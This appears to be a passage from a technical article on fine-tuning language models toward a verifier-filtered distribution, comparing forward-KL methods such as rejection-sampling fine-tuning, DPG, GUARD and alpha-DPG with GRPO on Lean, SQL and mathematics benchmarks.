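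## Training directly towards the filtered distribution

With a small β, KL-control barely penalises the wrong proportions among valid outputs, and with β = 0 those proportions depend on the update rule. A trainer who wants p* can target it directly by minimising the forward KL, KL(p* ‖ π). Dymetman suggests this direction because invalid outputs make the reverse KL infinite but drop out of the forward KL, since their probability under p* is zero. If outputs have a maximum length, the forward KL is finite for every policy with full support. It starts at log(1/A₁) for the base model, which is 0.69 in the five-output example, and is zero only at p*.

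### Fitting the policy to valid samples

Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p* ‖ π) = Σ p*(y) log p*(y) − Σ p*(y) log π(y)

The first sum does not depend on the policy. Since p*(y) = a(y)v(y)/A₁, minimising the divergence means maximising

Σ p*(y) log π(y) = (1/A₁) E_a[v(y) log π(y)]

This is the average log-likelihood of the base model's valid outputs. A trainer can therefore draw outputs from the base model, discard the invalid ones and fine-tune the model on the rest with ordinary supervised learning. Developers were already using this method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, when Kruszewski and colleagues pointed out that it minimises the forward KL to p*.

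The samples have to come from the base model. If the trainer draws new ones from the current policy after every update, the average gradient becomes that of log μ, which has the same value for every fully valid policy on a given prompt. The trainer also has to balance the prompts. If each prompt gets the same number of draws, one with A₁ = 0.5 supplies 50 times as many training examples as one with A₁ = 0.01, and a model that can't fit both will fit the easy one better. Keeping an equal number of valid outputs per prompt fixes this, but the hard prompt then needs 50 times as many draws.

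A fixed set of samples is also easy to overfit. In Kim and colleagues' task of writing texts that contain "amazing", A₁ was 0.0023, so 800,000 draws would yield about 1,800 training texts. Supervised training on such texts improved the model for a while and then stalled.

### Distributional policy gradient

Distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Khalifa and colleagues used in their 2020 paper, samples from the current policy but still aims at p*. It rewrites the gradient as an average over the policy's own outputs:

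−∇KL(p* ‖ π) = Σ p*(y) ∇ log π(y) = E_π[(p*(y)/π(y)) ∇ log π(y)]

One update goes as follows:

1. Draw several outputs from the current policy for each prompt, and run the verifier on them.
2. Compute a(y)/π(y) for each valid output, and assign zero to each invalid one.
3. Average these numbers for each prompt to estimate A₁.
4. Divide each number by the estimate, which gives the weight p*(y)/π(y).
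5. Subtract 1 from each weight, then make outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely.

The third step holds because the average of a(y)v(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples is Σ a(y)v(y), which is A₁. This is importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to compute an average under another. The 1 in the last step is a baseline, since the weights average to 1.

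Dymetman's lopsided policy gives the five outputs probabilities of (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01). After subtracting 1, the weights are 3.0 for y₁, 7.8 for y₂, −0.59 for y₃ and −1 for the two invalid outputs. The policy produces y₃ more than twice as often as p* does, so the update makes y₃ less likely even though it is valid. REINFORCE would give all three valid outputs the same positive weight.

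DPG has an advantage over rejection-sampling fine-tuning because valid samples become more common as the policy improves. But it still learns nothing from a prompt when every sample fails, which happens 96 per cent of the time with four samples and a success rate of 1 per cent.

The weights can also vary enormously. In the nearly collapsed policy from earlier, y₂ had a probability of 0.0001 and the forward KL gave its score a gradient of 0.44. DPG estimates that gradient from an output that appears about once in 10,000 samples, with a weight of 4,400 when it does. Long outputs make this worse. If the policy's log-probabilities differ from the base model's by an average of 0.01 per token, their probabilities for a 1,000-token proof differ by a factor of about 22,000.

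The third problem comes from the forward KL itself, so better estimates would not remove it. Suppose one method accounts for 10 per cent of p*. A fully valid policy that makes this method a thousand times rarer has a forward KL of about 0.60. A policy that is wrong 45 per cent of the time, but whose valid answers match the proportions in p*, has about the same forward KL. A model that can't both keep rare methods and avoid mistakes may therefore end up making a lot of mistakes.

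### Rejecting the remaining invalid outputs

Kim and colleagues handle those mistakes at inference. Their method, GUARD, trains a policy towards p* and then samples from it until an output passes the verifier. The final outputs follow π⁺, the policy conditioned on validity, and each takes 1/μ draws on average. The forward KL equals log(1/μ) + KL(p* ‖ π⁺), which is the logarithm of the average number of draws plus the error in the final proportions. Reducing it therefore limits both, and an invalid output adds only computing time.

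They tested GUARD on the "amazing" task and on a story task. For the stories, the base model was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories, and each prompt was a gloomy two-sentence opening. A story was valid if a sentiment classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positivity.

| Task | Valid, base model | Valid, trained policy | Draws per output, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 | 2.4 |
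| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 | 3.3 |

On the first task, 800,000 training samples pay for themselves after about 1,850 outputs, if we ignore the cost of the gradient steps.

Prompting the model to meet the constraint also raised the share of valid texts without any training, but it distorted the distribution. On the first task, the average similarity between two texts was 0.365 under p*, 0.372 for GUARD with DPG and 0.488 for GUARD with prompting. The prompted model tended to use "amazing" near the start, while p* spreads it across all positions. Prompting was more useful as a starting point for DPG, because it provided plenty of valid samples from the beginning. On the first task, the policies trained this way beat every supervised one on both acceptance rate and closeness to p*.

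Kim and colleagues also tried a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which converges to p* exactly. Each step takes at least as much compute as a complete run of rejection sampling, and the sampler converged very slowly.

Like rejection sampling from the base model, GUARD needs a verifier at the time of use. Filtering also can't correct the proportions among the outputs that pass. For example, if a policy has collapsed onto one proof, filtering its outputs returns that proof every time.

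### Moving between forward and reverse KL

Users without a verifier may prefer fewer mistakes to more variety. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore minimise an α-divergence, with α between 0 (forward KL) and 1 (reverse KL). Their method, α-DPG, gives each sampled output the pseudo-reward

R(y) = [(p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

In practice, they drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α), cap the result at 10, and subtract the average for the other outputs to the same prompt. They report that without the cap, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower.

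As α approaches 1, the exponent 1 − α approaches zero. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, but zero stays zero, so a valid output gets nearly the same reward whatever its probability under p*. These are the weights for the lopsided policy after subtracting the policy's average:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ and y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 each |
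| α = 0 (DPG) | 3.0 | 7.8 | −0.59 | −1.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.19 | 2.16 | −0.17 | −0.81 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.01 | −0.92 |
| α = 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.020 | −0.98 |
| REINFORCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.98 |

At α = 0.9, the update still makes y₃ slightly less likely. At α = 0.999, it reinforces all three valid outputs almost equally, and the method becomes REINFORCE with a baseline.

The cap reduces the variance but also removes much of the forward KL's advantage. In the nearly collapsed policy, capping the pseudo-reward of y₂ at 10 cuts the average gradient on y₂'s score from 0.44 to about 0.001, no larger than the rescaled gradient of the reverse KL. Capped training can keep a policy from losing an output, but it does little to restore one that is already lost.

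Estimating A₁ from the same few samples has a similar effect. Kruszewski and colleagues used four outputs per problem, so the estimated weights for each problem sum to 4 and none can exceed 4. If only one output is valid, its weight is 4 whatever its probability under the base model, so the base model's proportions can influence an update only when at least two outputs are valid. Kruszewski and colleagues also tried estimating A₁ separately from 128 base-model samples and found no clear benefit.

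### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. They took about 10,000 solvable problems from the public Lean Workbook collection and held out 200 for testing. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step. Most runs drew four proofs for each of 128 problems at each step, so each problem came up about three times during training. For the test, they drew 256 proofs per problem. They also measured the variety of the proofs by the entropy of their premises, the earlier lemmas and theorems that a proof uses.

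| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems solved | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 | 3.94 |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 | 175 | 4.27 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 176 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 177 | 3.87 |
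| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 172 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 172 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 163 | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 163 | 2.54 |

(GRPO here is a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.)

The results closely match the theory's prediction for α near 1. At α = 0.999, α-DPG solved one more problem than unpenalised GRPO, with similar precision and variety. Lower values of α traded precision for coverage. At α = 0.25, α-DPG solved 15 more problems than unpenalised GRPO, a gap too large to dismiss. GRPO collapsed completely on at least one test problem, where all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical.

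The claim that α-DPG has the best coverage of all the methods is much weaker. Each test problem counts for half a point of pass@256, so α = 0.25 leads the base model by four problems, GRPO with a strong penalty by three and training on pass@k by two. Kruszewski and colleagues report that three problems became unsolvable at α = 0.25, so the model must have gained seven. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. The results also vary considerably between neighbouring settings. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 lost nine problems, and raising it to 0.98 regained four.

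Changing β had almost the same effect as changing α. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 in GRPO added 12 solved problems and lowered pass@1 by 9.3 points, while lowering α from 0.999 to 0.25 added 14 and lowered pass@1 by 9.7 points. The penalised run also used slightly more varied premises than the run at α = 0.25. So the size of β may matter as much as the direction of the KL divergence. But Kruszewski and colleagues tried 13 values of α and only one strong penalty. Penalties between 0 and 0.1 might have given results in the middle of the range, where α-DPG looks most useful. Even there, the bonus for unlikely proofs solved as many problems as α = 0.9 with slightly better precision.

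None of these policies came close to p*, which would have a pass@1 of 100 per cent on solvable problems. The optimum of KL-control at β = 0.1 would also be right more than 99 per cent of the time on any problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts, but the trained policy's pass@1 was only 61 per cent. The runs were short and the test problems were new to the models, so the experiment mostly compares the directions in which the objectives push a policy early in training, and gives less evidence about where the policies would end up.

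Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a low α and raising it during training to find out why low α preserves variety. If the final policy stays varied, the path of training matters. If it ends up as narrow as a policy trained at high α throughout, the cause is the range of policies the model can represent. They leave this test to future work, along with tests on code and on larger models. The same test would help with Dymetman's bigram experiment, where limited capacity and stalled optimisation are hard to separate.

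### Replaying correct answers

Li and colleagues offer independent evidence, including on SQL, a language for querying databases. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a set of database questions, and counted a question as easy if the base model answered it correctly in at least six of eight attempts. Of the 8,958 questions, 2,248 were easy. Their method replays the base model's correct answers to the easy questions and uses the reward only on the rest. With forward KL, the replay is rejection-sampling fine-tuning restricted to easy questions. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from two distributions to their even mixture.

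They tested the models on new BIRD questions, on a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and on six mathematics benchmarks that had nothing to do with the training:

| Method | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
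| Replay, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Replay, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, forward-KL replay and the reverse-KL penalty performed almost identically. Replay did much better on Spider and mathematics, so its main benefit was protecting abilities that the training did not exercise. That protection is valuable, but p* for a database question doesn't specify how the model should solve mathematics problems.

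The comparison also changes several things at once. The reverse-KL penalty used the policy's own samples and had a weight of only 0.01, a tenth of the weight of the strong penalty in the Lean experiment. Li and colleagues chose 0.01 because the model learned no better than with DAPO at weights above 0.02. Replay used stored correct answers and covered only the easy questions.

Li and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which they kept the replay and changed only its divergence. The base model's correct answers to easy questions are samples from p*, so changing the divergence changes how the policy is fitted to p*. Their α runs in the opposite direction from Kruszewski and colleagues' α. In the convention used here, as α fell from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 to 0, pass@16 rose from 69.1 to 69.8 to 70.4 to 71.6 on BIRD and from 80.1 to 82.5 to 83.6 to 85.7 on Spider. Accuracy with one attempt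 on BIRD hardly changed. This is probably their best evidence for forward KL, although the divergences may also differ in how strongly they pull on the policy.

One variant, which used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, replayed correct answers to all the questions, including hard ones, while also training on all the questions with the reward. Its pass@16 on BIRD was 76.6, higher than even the base model's, but its accuracy with one attempt was 57.4, slightly below GRPO's. Fitting the base model's correct answers on more questions increased coverage but reduced precision, as a low α did in Lean.

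In another experiment, Li and colleagues built a base model that answered SQL questions in five styles. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most outputs followed a single style, while forward KL kept much more variety.

Their mathematics results are less convincing. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k over seven benchmarks was 70.4 with forward-KL replay and 68.0 with the reverse-KL penalty. Almost all of the difference comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, where replay solved five more of the 60 problems. The differences on the other five benchmarks nearly cancel.

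### Changing the penalty alone

The comparison of penalties in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* applied the reward to every problem and changed only the direction of the KL divergence from the base model. These are the pass@16 scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Benchmark | Forward-KL penalty | Reverse-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
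| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL did better on five of the six benchmarks, and on a measure that should reward variety. This doesn't contradict the Lean results, because a forward-KL penalty encourages the model to keep the base model's mistakes as well as its correct outputs, whereas a forward-KL fit to p* preserves only the correct ones.

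How the KL penalty enters the gradient can also matter. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 53 per cent without a penalty, 51 per cent with a penalty that treated each token separately, and 64 per cent when the update for each token also accounted for the penalties on later tokens.

Forward KL has worked in larger models with another target. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect rare but useful words such as "wait" and "however", which can start a new line of reasoning. The researchers copied the current policy's next-token distribution, removed tokens less than 2 per cent as likely as the top one, and rescaled the rest. A forward-KL penalty pulled the policy towards this copy, but only at unlikely tokens that the update would otherwise suppress.

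With Qwen3-14B-Base, Huang and colleagues' method averaged 60.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above the best earlier method they tested. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model stably for 3,000 steps. They changed both the penalty and its reference distribution, so their results don't isolate the effect of the KL divergence's direction. Their filter removes improbable tokens rather than the wrong answers a verifier removes. It also filters the current policy instead of the base model, so the penalty doesn't restore any of the base model's solution methods that the policy has dropped.
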